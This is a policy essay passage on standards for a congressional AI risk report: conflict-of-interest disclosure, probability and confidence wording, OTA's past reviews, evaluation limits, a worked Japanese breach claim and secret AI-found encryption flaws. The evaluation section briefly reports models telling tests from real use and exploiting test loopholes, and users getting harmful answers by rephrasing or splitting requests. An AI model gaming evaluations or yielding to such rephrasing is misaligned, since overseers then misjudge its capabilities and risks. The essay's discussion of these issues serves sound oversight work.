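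Publishing conflicts of interest in the report helps only if the definition of a conflict covers the ties that readers care about. In February 2021 a 14-member committee published a study of drug companies that sold intravenous drugs in oversized vials, which left patients paying for medicine that went to waste. Congress had requested the study, which cost $1.2 million. The committee advised Congress not to make the companies pay back the cost of the wasted medicine.

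POGO found that seven members had current or past financial ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while he served. Two more had conflicts that the Academies disclosed as unavoidable, so nine of the 14 had ties of some kind.

POGO's account shows how easily opponents could dismiss the recommendation, but not that the recommendation was wrong. The 2003 policy did not cover past ties, which probably explains some of the omissions, though the Merck work was current. The present form would catch much more, because it covers paid work from the previous five years.

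POGO thought the 2021 policy was still too weak. It wanted the Academies to exclude anyone with a relevant tie in the past ten years, with published exceptions, and to abolish the $15,000 threshold. It also wanted experts who present to a committee to disclose their interests, and the Academies to disclose their own income from interested companies. A congressional committee could easily copy these two disclosure rules.

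### The attribution committee and ties to advocates

House Republicans have made a different complaint, that the Academies pay too little attention to committee members' ties with activists. On April 21, 2026, Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to McNutt about a committee that studied how far climate change influences individual heat waves, storms and other extreme events. The letter concerned its members' connections with groups that support lawsuits against fossil fuel companies.

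The chairmen named two members. One had done research for World Weather Attribution, whose studies often appear in such lawsuits, and had taken part in a programme for judges sponsored by a Columbia University centre that supports plaintiffs. The other had received speaking awards from the Environmental Law Institute for teaching judges about climate science. The chairmen did not identify a financial stake in any lawsuit, but they asked why a financial conflict disqualifies a member when a professional, political or legal one only has to be disclosed.

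A researcher whose career rests on a method has a strong reason to want a favourable verdict on it. The Academies' 2003 policy partly explains why this interest is treated differently from a financial one. It describes conflict rules as objective tests that do not require anyone to judge a person's character or capacity for fairness. Officials can check whether someone owns shares, but deciding which opinions are disqualifying requires much more judgment, and whoever decides can shape the result.

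The chairmen also implied that the Academies had relaxed their rules in January 2025. POGO's letter suggests otherwise, at least for financial ties, because the $15,000 floor and the "directly and predictably" test it quoted were already in the 2021 policy. If the Academies weakened their treatment of non-financial ties, they may have done so in 2021, when they replaced a definition that covered "other" interests. The chairmen had apparently not compared the January version with the previous one, since they asked how the two differed.

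The Academies' spokesman, William Kearney, replied through the press that they were following their "normal, rigorous processes, including peer review". *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) reports his reply and also examines the critics. A research firm with Republican clients had sent at least nine records requests to universities where members worked. The American Enterprise Institute, whose scholar Roger Pielke Jr. first raised the complaint, received $120,000 from the oil industry's main trade association in 2024. Babin's campaigns had raised over $480,000 from oil and gas since 2014. These facts are a reason to check the critics' claims, but they don't answer the question about non-financial ties.

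The Academies handled one appointment badly. On November 4, 2024, Pielke objected to the inclusion of Delta Merner, who worked on climate litigation for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Academies almost certainly knew about her job when they appointed her, but they removed her only on January 2, 2025, the day an oil industry website repeated the objection. Deciding before the first meeting whether her job was compatible with the policy, and publishing the reasons, would have looked much less like a concession. Another member, a lawyer, had already resigned because she feared records requests and attacks by conservative groups.

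The published report was fairly cautious. The National Academies' release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), gives high confidence for heat and cold and the lowest for events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes. That is some evidence against the charge that the authors wrote the report to help plaintiffs. The argument continued after the report came out in mid-July. The House Science Committee (2026) complained that the Academies were withholding records under "broad, categorical assertions of privilege or confidentiality". *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, accused Republicans of campaigning against the report because they feared its findings.

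The Republicans had better evidence in a related case. The Academies had co-produced a manual on scientific evidence for federal judges. According to the House Science Committee, a lawyer affiliated with a firm that sues fossil fuel companies had contributed substantially to its climate chapter without attribution. The manual's authors defended its peer review, and McNutt at first declined to take the chapter down. SEJ's *Top Science Body Deletes Climate Chapter From Judges’ Manual* reports that the Academies removed it from their website in August 2026, saying that questions about how they had developed it "warrant an independent review". Not disclosing a contributor is a serious failure even if the chapter is accurate.

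A separate dispute shows the risk of promising too much. In 2025 the Academies started a quick review of whether greenhouse gases endanger health, while the government was relying partly on a report by five authors chosen by the Energy Department. An internal memo said the Academies' committee would exclude people who had "publicly taken strong positions" that others could see as politically driven. The House Oversight Committee (2026) later complained that many members of the review committee had made public statements in line with its findings. The Academies had also rejected one scientist as an author over possible bias and then used her as a reviewer. This could be sensible, since reviewers do not control the text, but the Academies refused to hand over documents on how they decided.

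The chairmen of the Science Committee suggested rules like FACA's, requiring balanced points of view and open meetings. Only four of the attribution committee's 36 meetings had been open to the public. More openness would help at the evidence-gathering stage. But FACA did not stop agencies from relabelling their advisers as representatives, and it has no formula for a balanced committee, so Congress would still have to specify which opinions need balancing.

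### Sorting the ties of AI experts

AI makes the usual tests harder to apply. The "directly and predictably" test works well for a study of drug reimbursement, where the committee's advice could change a company's income. A report on whether AI might escape human control in ten years may have no predictable effect on anyone's shares. The 2003 policy allowed for an employee of an aerospace company to serve on a broad study of space missions. By the same reasoning, an employee of an AI developer could help write a broad report on AI risk.

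A congressional committee should name the organisations to which candidates must disclose ties, so that no one has to predict share prices to decide what to report. The list could include every company whose systems the report assesses or whose business its recommendations would restrict, as well as the trade associations and advocacy groups lobbying on the subject.

Research funding needs different treatment too. Under the Academies' form, a grant awarded on merit with no restrictions does not count as a conflict, and candidates need not report it as a relationship, whether it comes from an AI company or from a foundation that campaigns for AI regulation. Many AI researchers may need such grants, so excluding everyone who has one would rule out too many candidates. But readers should know about these grants, and about any free computing power or special access to a company's models.

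Public positions are the hardest part. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included the heads of leading AI companies and academics who wanted those companies to face tighter rules. So a committee has to ask each prospective author for their view of the danger, because it cannot guess that view from their employer or assume that a panel split between industry and academia has a range of views on extinction.

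Excluding everyone with a strong opinion would leave out many of the people who have studied the question longest. Excluding only people with company ties would be unfair, because an advocacy group's lobbyist has a job that depends on the danger seeming serious, just as an AI company's lobbyist has one that depends on new rules seeming unnecessary. The fairest rule is probably to bar both lobbyists from writing the report but let them testify or sit on an advisory panel.

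| Tie | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Current job, board seat, paid consulting or shares in a listed company | Exclude from authorship |
| Current paid lobbying, litigation or expert-witness work on the report's subject, for any side | Exclude from authorship |
| A legal agreement that prevents the person from disclosing a tie or criticising a listed organisation | Exclude unless the other party waives it |
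| Job at a listed company or advocacy group in the last five years, now over | Balance |
| Research grants, computing power or special model access from a listed organisation or a foundation that campaigns on AI | Balance |
| Strong public position on extinction risk, or on the harm that AI regulation would do | Balance |
| Unpaid advice, a single speaking fee, or an adult relative's job | Disclose |

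Owning shares in an AI company should disqualify a candidate, whatever the shares are worth, because stakes in private companies are hard to price and can grow quickly. Diversified funds should stay exempt. Large technology companies make up a good part of most broad American stock funds, so without the exemption almost nobody with a pension could serve. A spouse's or dependent child's job and shares should count as the candidate's own.

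To balance the report, the chair and the ranking member could each write down the strongest objection they expect to it. For each objection, the staff would then have to appoint at least one author who takes it seriously and has the expertise to argue it. This would give both parties influence over the range of views without letting them choose the authors, a practice that caused trouble at OTA. Balance does not require equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, which would give a fringe view the same weight as a common one and turn every appointment into a negotiation.

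Sometimes the only person who understands a system works for the company that built it. The committee can usually interview that person as a witness. If it needs them as an author, it should follow the Academies' exception and explain publicly why no one else was suitable. It should also limit that author's role. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers oversight boards but not study committees, bars members with a financial conflict from the decisions it affects. Similarly, a company engineer could help explain how a model works but take no part in the chapter on regulation.

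### A model disclosure form

The form below broadly follows the Academies' form but covers more funding and fewer publications. Everyone who drafts the report should fill it in, including committee staff, contractors and any fellow whose salary an outside organisation pays. The default look-back is five years. As of December 2026, that period begins before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and covers nearly all of the commercial boom in chatbots. POGO's ten-year period would add a lot of old academic work for little gain. The limit does not apply to current holdings or continuing obligations, since someone who left a company eight years ago may still own its shares.

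- **Role.** Name, current employer, who pays the salary, and which parts of the report the person will write.
- **Current financial interests.** Shares, options, promised equity, patents and loans connected with a listed organisation, including those of a spouse, partner or dependent child. Give the value in bands, such as under $15,000, $15,000 to $100,000, and above $100,000.
- **Work in the last five years.** Jobs, consulting, board seats, legal work and advisory roles, paid or not, with dates. If a consulting firm or speakers' bureau made the payment, name the client behind it.
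- **Research support in the last five years.** Funder, amount, and any condition on publication. Include grants to the person's laboratory or institution, computing credits and early access to models.
- **Future work.** Job applications, offers and negotiations with listed organisations.
- **Restrictions.** Any agreement that limits what the person may reveal or criticise, with the name of the other party.
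- **Public positions.** Up to ten statements from the last five years on the report's central question, including the strongest one. Add any open letter the person signed.
- **Present view.** In about 100 words, how likely and how serious the person thinks the main danger is, and what evidence would change their mind.
- **Anything else** that a reasonable critic would want to know.

The field on present views is meant to let readers judge whether an author is "open to new learning." People may give polite answers that mean little. But if an author cannot name any evidence that would change their mind, the committee learns something useful, and critics can compare each answer with the finished report.

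For an imaginary professor, the published entry might read: "Professor Lee will write the chapter on cyberattacks. She owns no shares in a listed organisation. Her laboratory received $200,000 from an AI company in 2024, with no limits on publication, and free computing power from the same company in 2025. She signed an open letter in 2023 calling for limits on AI development. She thinks a major AI-assisted attack on the power grid is unlikely before 2029, and would change her mind if an AI system completed one in a realistic test." Lee's grant might bias her in favour of AI companies, and her letter suggests a bias towards limits on AI development. She could serve if another author had no company funding and another was sceptical of limits.

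The committee should publish the whole form, apart from home addresses and similar details, and should tell candidates this before they fill it in so that they can decide whether to take part. The Academies call their form confidential, but the House Oversight Committee obtained copies from the greenhouse gas study and reproduced one member's form in a public letter. The form's questions should also be narrow, since the lawyer who left the attribution committee was worried about exposure of her other work.

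The forms should go online at least 20 days before the first drafting meeting, with an address for comments. The staff director would then publish a one- or two-sentence decision on each objection. Authors should report any change in their interests within a week, because a job offer from an AI company halfway through the work matters as much as one before it. If the committee later removes an author, it should give the reason and state which passages that person had written.

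## Setting out the evidence and the degree of certainty

To judge whether a particular claim is true, readers need to see what it rests on and how sure the authors are. A disclosure form can only warn them that an author may be biased. Congress's rules for committee reports don't require a statement of either the basis for a claim or its degree of certainty. The National Academies, the executive agencies and the intelligence agencies all have written standards for claims, and each standard covers something that the others leave out. OTA relied more on habit, and in 1993 its staff examined how well that had worked.

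### Support, reproducibility and likelihood

The National Academies ask reviewers of a consensus study whether evidence, analysis and argument support its conclusions. That support might include references to the literature, an analysis of data, or the pros and cons of each alternative, including leaving things as they are. It must appear in the report itself, so a committee cannot base a finding on its members' knowledge alone. Under the guidelines, reviewers judge whether the argument is sound and set aside whether they agree with the result.

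The committee must also admit uncertainty and gaps in the evidence. If a conclusion rests mainly on value judgments or the committee's collective opinion, the committee must say so and give reasons. This rule often matters in reports on AI. For example, whether a chatbot could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus is a hard factual question, but whether the government should therefore restrict the chatbot depends on how much safety people would trade for useful research. Putting both in one sentence makes a value judgment look like a factual finding.

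The Academies' guidelines do not set a vocabulary for doubt, so one committee's "likely" could be another committee's "possible".

The White House budget office's 2002 guidelines on information quality require executive agencies that release influential scientific information to be open enough about their data and methods that a qualified outsider could redo the analysis and get roughly the same result. If an agency cannot release the data, for example because they contain trade secrets, it must run especially rigorous robustness checks and disclose which ones it ran. These checks repeat the analysis with different methods or assumptions to see whether the answer changes. A congressional committee could adopt this rule for evidence it cannot publish.

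Reproducibility has limits, though. A second analyst might get the same score for an AI model on a cybersecurity test, but the score could still be a poor guide to what the model would do if a criminal used it.

The intelligence agencies have the most detailed rules for expressing uncertainty, and Congress prompted those rules. After the September 11, 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, it passed a law in 2004 requiring evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express their uncertainty, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. Congress has never imposed a similar requirement on its own committees.

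The current rules are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Directive 203. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms, both tied to the same seven percentage ranges.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
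| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen or is true. Confidence describes how good the basis for that estimate is, including the amount and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. Suppose analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that a hacking group will attack a power company this year. They might think so because the group attacked a power company in ten of the last twenty years, or they might know almost nothing about the group and have two informants who disagree. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but confidence should be much lower in the second. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in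 the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

Analysts have to separate what their sources reported from what they assumed or concluded. If an argument depends on one assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should mention significant contrary information, consider other explanations, and name indicators that would change the judgment if observed. They should not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

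A committee would need to revise the directive before using it for AI. The National Intelligence University found that the original 2007 version never defined levels of confidence, so agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 text lists what confidence may be based on but still does not define "high" or "low". The committee could define high confidence as agreement among several independent, good sources with no serious contrary evidence, moderate confidence as credible evidence that is of only one kind or has important gaps, and low confidence as thin, indirect or conflicting evidence.

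The table also stops at 1 percent. This hardly matters for most intelligence questions, but some people who worry about AI think a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe would justify a lot of spending. A committee should give a number for any probability below 1 percent and explain where it came from.

When nobody has seen an event before, giving a probability range with a low confidence level seems more honest than writing "could", which is true of almost anything. Some experts will reasonably object that percentages give a false impression of precision, and a single figure such as 37 percent usually would.

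### What OTA's staff found in OTA's reports

In autumn 1992 John Gibbons, director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), authorised five staff members to assess the policy analysis in its full reports. They published their results internally the next May as *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). The outsiders they consulted thought very highly of OTA, and one called it the best policy analysis group in the government.

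The five staff members read 18 reports, which the managers of OTA's nine programmes had chosen as examples of good policy analysis. They judged lapses of objectivity to be a problem in seven. (A later chapter of their document gives the proportion as one-third, which would be six.) Some lapses were minor, but in one report the arguments were so one-sided or so poorly supported that critics could have called it outright advocacy. A few others never justified a controversial premise. For example, one explained how to carry out a policy without giving any reason to think it worthwhile.

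Managers had picked reports they were proud of, so the rate across all of OTA's work may well have been higher. The team said it could not generalise from these 18 reports.

Four former congressional staff, two who had worked for Republicans and two for Democrats, separately assessed 12 reports and found lapses in five. Ten of those 12 were also in the team's sample. The staff and the team each found lapses in five of the ten. They agreed that two reports had lapses and two did not, and disagreed about the other six.

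The groups agreed on four of the ten reports, but they would have agreed on five on average if each had picked five at random. Ten reports are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that "objective" was too vague a test for readers to apply consistently. The team attributed the result to disagreement about what the word meant. A committee would do better to ask narrower questions about its draft, such as whether it gives a reason for its main premise, whether it mentions the best contrary study, and whether a reader would know which sentences are recommendations.

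The policy options were the weakest part of the reports. On a scale of one to five, the team's scores averaged 3.8 for describing the problem and 2.8 for the options. Usually, staff brainstormed the options or the project director thought them up. About eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of their options' cost, effectiveness or possible side effects. Congressional staff were almost unanimous that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) should not list options without analysing them.

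All of these were full reports, so they had been through the advisory panels and outside reviews that OTA used for its major work, but those steps did not prevent the lapses. The team partly attributed the weak options to the fact that reviewers saw chapters near the end of a project, when the options already existed.

The team sorted the reports into 13 that started from a problem, such as how to improve fuel economy, and five that started from a technology and asked what it might do. The technology reports scored one point lower on describing the issue and 0.7 lower on the options. The team suggested that today's problems may be easier to grasp than tomorrow's. Five reports is a small sample, but an AI risk report that began by asking what AI might do would be of the second kind. A report that started from a defined harm, such as attacks on hospitals, might be easier to do well.

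Only three of the 18 reports included options for a smaller federal role. One outside expert thought that OTA typically favoured federal intervention over markets or state action. The team didn't investigate whether that was fair, and pointed out that Congress mostly wants to know what Congress can do, but it warned that leaving out other solutions could look like ideological bias. An AI report that offers only new regulations will look biased to many Republicans. The report could also include existing liability law, state action, insurance and doing nothing, and analyse them as carefully as the other options.

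Seven of the reports also made open or disguised recommendations. The team thought three of the seven had enough data and analysis to justify doing so. Most of the congressional staff accepted that OTA could favour one option if the evidence for it was overwhelming.

Most staff then working in Congress told the team that they had time to read only the summary. But the summary closely followed the order of the chapters in only seven of the 18 reports, so a reader who doubted a claim could not always find its support. The summary of an AI report needs to give the likelihood and confidence next to each claim, with the page number of the evidence, because most members of Congress will never see caveats that appear only in a later chapter.

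### Why evidence about AI needs extra care

The first difficulty is that tests of AI models go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report is a regular assessment that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. It came out in February 2026 and used evidence from before December 2025. As of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

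The OTA reports studied by the 1993 team took an average of 26 months. At that pace, a committee's report on AI would contain test results for models that few people still used.

Findings that AI cannot do something are the most likely to become outdated. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their summary that "current systems lack the capabilities" for scenarios in which AI escapes everyone's control. That judgment was about the systems of late 2025, so a committee writing a year later would have to check it again before repeating it. A finding that a model can do something usually remains true, since later models are rarely worse. Authors can avoid most of this problem by using the past tense. "In October 2026, two leading models failed this test" will still be true in 2028, but "AI cannot do this" may be false before the report is published.

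Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make, because the same model may do much better with more computing time, better tools or a cleverly worded request. Bengio and colleagues report that some users still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A test that uses only simple requests could therefore miss a danger.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and someone who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance. If testers try 20 times and the model always fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so "the model failed every attempt" doesn't mean much unless readers know how many attempts there were.

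Tests can also mislead in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which scores before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than a test. In one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, but that does not mean it could break into 77 percent of companies. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and they sometimes exploit loopholes in the test, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

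Much of the data belongs to AI developers, who can see how people use their systems when hardly anyone else can. Their security analyses are an important source of evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. But the companies also have reasons to slant these analyses, since a frightening one advertises how powerful their models are and a reassuring one may keep regulators away. An AI risk report should therefore attribute such claims to the company, say whether anyone outside the company has checked them, and explain its own handling of any evidence it could not publish.

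Claims about things that have not happened are the hardest, because the only evidence may be laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical arguments. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker than finding that the models would help, but it easily turns into "AI can help terrorists build weapons" by the time it reaches a hearing. A careful report would give the company's test result, then the report's own estimate of how likely a novice is to succeed, and in a separate sentence the level of confidence in that estimate.

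The table below sets out what an AI risk report should give readers with each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can support | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documented incident | The harm has happened | Date, who investigated, and how they know that AI was involved |
| Test of a model | This model did or did not do the task in these conditions | Model, test date, tools, number of attempts, and who ran and paid for the test |
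| Company's account of its own systems | A claim that the report attributes to the company | The company's interest, and whether any outsider saw the data |
| Forecast or survey | What these people expected on that date | Who answered, the exact question, and how widely the answers varied |
| Theoretical argument | How a danger could come about | The assumption it depends on most, and what follows if that is wrong |

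### How the International AI Safety Report handles doubt

The International AI Safety Report is the closest model for a congressional committee because it covers the same subject and has to satisfy governments that disagree. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

Bengio and colleagues grade the evidence mostly in words and state that it is uneven across risks. They describe the evidence on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated images and video, as robust. They warn that the evidence on dangers that depend on future abilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Within each topic, they try to separate what people have documented from how common it is. For example, they write that criminals' use of AI-generated content is well documented but that systematic data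 on its prevalence are limited. Each section then lists evidence gaps.

This helps readers see which dangers have already caused harm. But the summary doesn't use a fixed scale like the one in Directive 203, so readers can't tell whether "plausible" means 10 percent or 60 percent. The report also puts an asterisk beside references that come largely from AI companies. A committee could easily do the same, which would let readers see at a glance how much of a chapter relied on the industry.

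When experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues usually describe the competing positions without resolving them. For example, they explain that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the ones that AI replaces, while others expect much lower employment and wages. They report that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing. This is fair to both camps, but a member of Congress can't learn from it whether economists split evenly or nine to one, which a short survey would show.

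The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses two methods to describe the future of AI. It presents forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The scenarios range from stagnation in AI progress by 2030 to an acceleration. Scenarios help with planning because they show a range of outcomes, but a reader may assume that all four are equally likely. Forecasts give the probabilities that scenarios lack, and later readers can check the forecasts against what happened.

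The report makes responsibility for its text unusually clear by naming Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, as chair and giving him "ultimate responsibility" for it. The panel that governments nominated gave only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI sent reviewers, but the writers decided which comments to accept and had full discretion over the content. The report recommends no particular policies.

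According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Bengio, even though he is responsible for it. This is a little strange, but it probably means that he vouches for the process and the summary of the research, and that readers should not treat every sentence as his opinion. Having one responsible person tells readers whom to ask about a mistake. It also gives critics one person to attack, and Bengio is a prominent voice on the dangers of AI who works with LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer systems.

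A congressional report with two leaders from different parties cannot copy this exactly. It could name a staff member responsible for each chapter's likelihood and confidence ratings, and have that person explain in a sentence or two any rating the leaders changed.

### A worked claim: data breaches in Japan

In the first half of October 2026, Japanese companies suddenly reported far more leaks of personal data. The figures come from a Japanese-language table in *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorised Access* (2026), published by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission counts the reports it receives when outsiders break into a company's systems. The daily rates below are those counts divided by the number of days.

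| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

In early October the commission received 51.9 reports a day, about nine times the April to June rate of 5.6 a day (514 reports in 91 days) and five times the September rate. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) cites a total of 1,256 reports for the whole of the previous fiscal year, or 3.4 a day, which makes the October rate fifteen times as high. All three multiples are correct, so a report has to state which baseline it is using.

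It would be easy to write that AI-powered attacks on Japan rose ninefold. The article *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the Japanese website Nippon.com, comes fairly close when it describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools". But the commission's table has no information about AI. It does not even count attacks. The number of reports per day is the product of four things:

reports per day = breaches per day × share that companies discover × share of those that they report × reports filed per breach

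If the number of breaches tripled, the share that companies discovered rose by half, and each discovered breach led to two reports instead of one, the number of reports would rise ninefold (3 × 1.5 × 2). These numbers are invented, but there is some reason to think that all three factors increased.

- **Discovery.** On October 9 the government's National Cybersecurity Office told businesses to inspect their access logs and check on their contractors, as Hayashi (2026), in *National Cybersecurity Office Issues Alert after Leaks through Unauthorised Access*, reported. Companies that looked may have found older break-ins. The commission counts a case in the month when it receives the report, so a breach from July could appear in October.
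- **Reporting.** On October 7 the commission itself issued a public warning, *Responding to Large-Scale Leaks* (2026). Companies must report leaks that may have happened as well as confirmed ones, and a warning could easily make a nervous company report a doubtful case.
- **Reports per breach.** If a company hires a contractor to handle its data and somebody breaks into the contractor, both may report the same event. One attack on a contractor with 50 clients could lead to 51 reports.

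The commission also warns that its figures are preliminary. In October, companies did not yet know how many people were affected in 197 of the 830 cases, or 24 percent. From April to August the proportion was about 6 percent.

Better reporting probably does not explain the whole increase. Reports had been rising every month since May, before either warning. There were 22 leaks affecting more than a million people in 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Some of the 22 may be the same event reported twice, but a company would have struggled to hide a leak that large even in April. The table also leaves out leaks that financial and telecommunications companies report through other ministries, so the real total could be larger.

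These figures don't measure AI's share of the reports. At the April to June rate, the commission would have expected about 90 reports in 16 days, so roughly 740 were extra. AI's share would be 89 percent if it caused all the extra reports, and zero if they came from a widespread software flaw or one busy criminal gang working by hand. The table is equally consistent with both explanations. To measure the share, investigators would need to examine individual cases for signs of AI, such as logs from the attackers' tools.

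*Similar Cyberattacks May Continue* (ScanNetSecurity, 2026) reports that in late October the National Cybersecurity Office described it as possible that attackers were using AI to research and break into targets. *AI Use in Attacks Highly Possible* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports that the office called this highly possible in a notice on November 5. In the same notice, the office suggested that attackers might be combining several low-risk weaknesses to get in. AI tools are well suited to this because they can try many combinations, but skilled people do it too. The office may have had new evidence in November, or the two publications may have summarised its view differently. In either case, "highly possible" has no agreed meaning in percentages.

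Before choosing a likelihood, drafters must define what counts as AI having contributed. If one attacker using a chatbot to write one email is enough, the claim is almost certainly true but useless. The entry below sets a threshold of a tenth. That figure is arbitrary, but it lets later evidence disprove the claim.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers' use of AI tools contributed to the rise in data breaches that Japanese companies reported in early October 2026. "Contributed" means that the rise would otherwise have been at least a tenth smaller. |
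| Likelihood | Likely (55–80 percent). |
| Confidence | Low. The committee has seen no case-by-case evidence of AI use, and relies mainly on a short government statement. |
| Sources | Personal Information Protection Commission of Japan, 最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向, preliminary counts for April 1 to October 16, 2026. National Cybersecurity Office notice of November 5, 2026, from press accounts. |
| Date checked | December 5, 2026 |
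| Observed | 830 reports in 16 days, or 51.9 a day, against 5.6 a day from April to June. |
| Assumption | The number of actual break-ins rose, and not only the number that companies found and reported. |
| Contrary evidence | Official warnings on October 7 and 9 may have led to more discoveries and reports. A contractor and its clients can report the same breach. The regulator's figures do not mention AI. |
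| Would raise the likelihood | Investigators examine a sample of the October cases and find signs of AI in many of them. |
| Would lower the likelihood | Final figures show that most reports came from a few contractors or one software flaw, or that most of the breaches happened before the summer. |

The likelihood is a judgment, and another careful author might choose "roughly even chance". "Very likely" would be too strong when the main evidence is a statement whose basis the committee has not seen. The entry also omits AI's share of the breaches, because any number would be invented.

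In the summary, the claim might read: "Companies in Japan reported data breaches about nine times as often in early October 2026 as in the spring. Attackers' use of AI probably contributed to the increase. We have low confidence in this judgment, because nobody has published an analysis of individual cases." This is two sentences longer than the careless version, and a hostile reader would find much less to attack. In the directive, "probably" and "likely" mean the same thing, so the entry and the summary should use the same word. The report would also need to explain why Japanese figures matter to Congress, perhaps just by noting that the same attackers and tools can reach American companies.

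A small staff won't have time to write an entry this full for every factual claim in a long report, which may have hundreds. It makes sense to write one for every claim in the summary and every claim that a recommendation depends on. Ordinary facts need only a source and a date. The staff should write the entries during the research, because an author who has already promised the chair a conclusion will find it harder to record contrary evidence honestly.

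## Using classified and company-held evidence

For some of the most serious claims about AI, a committee could not give readers a source they can check. The evidence may be classified, a company may treat it as a trade secret, or publishing it might show attackers what to do. Congress can often see such evidence, since committees can subpoena company records and the intelligence committees regularly read classified files. Readers can check the entry on Japan's data breaches against the regulator's table, but for these claims they have to decide how far to trust the committee.

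### The encryption findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not name the affected encryption. They wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the new federal post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

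Outsiders can usually test a claim about cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Checking the AES result takes experts, and even a computer-checked proof depends on somebody having stated the theorem correctly. On November 30, Anthropic released four papers about post-quantum encryption. A day later, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the only new attack in them would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

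Outsiders could not do this for the secret findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to…'*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the encryption completely. Some people online speculated that banks were days away from exposure. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that bitcoin plunged and a U.S. official felt the need to say "bank accounts are not being drained". A committee that writes imprecisely about secret evidence could cause similar alarm.

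Official statements added to the confusion. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive communications, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports. The same day, in a joint statement with two other federal cyber offices, the NSA said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, because the sterner one was for operators of classified and military networks, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. An adversary can record those networks' traffic now and decode it years later.

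The word "immediate" is also vague. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report of what the companies said in private. If the report is right, a committee should first ask in a closed hearing how much more computing power the companies meant. Ten times more might take one year's extra spending, but a billion times more would be out of reach for a long time.

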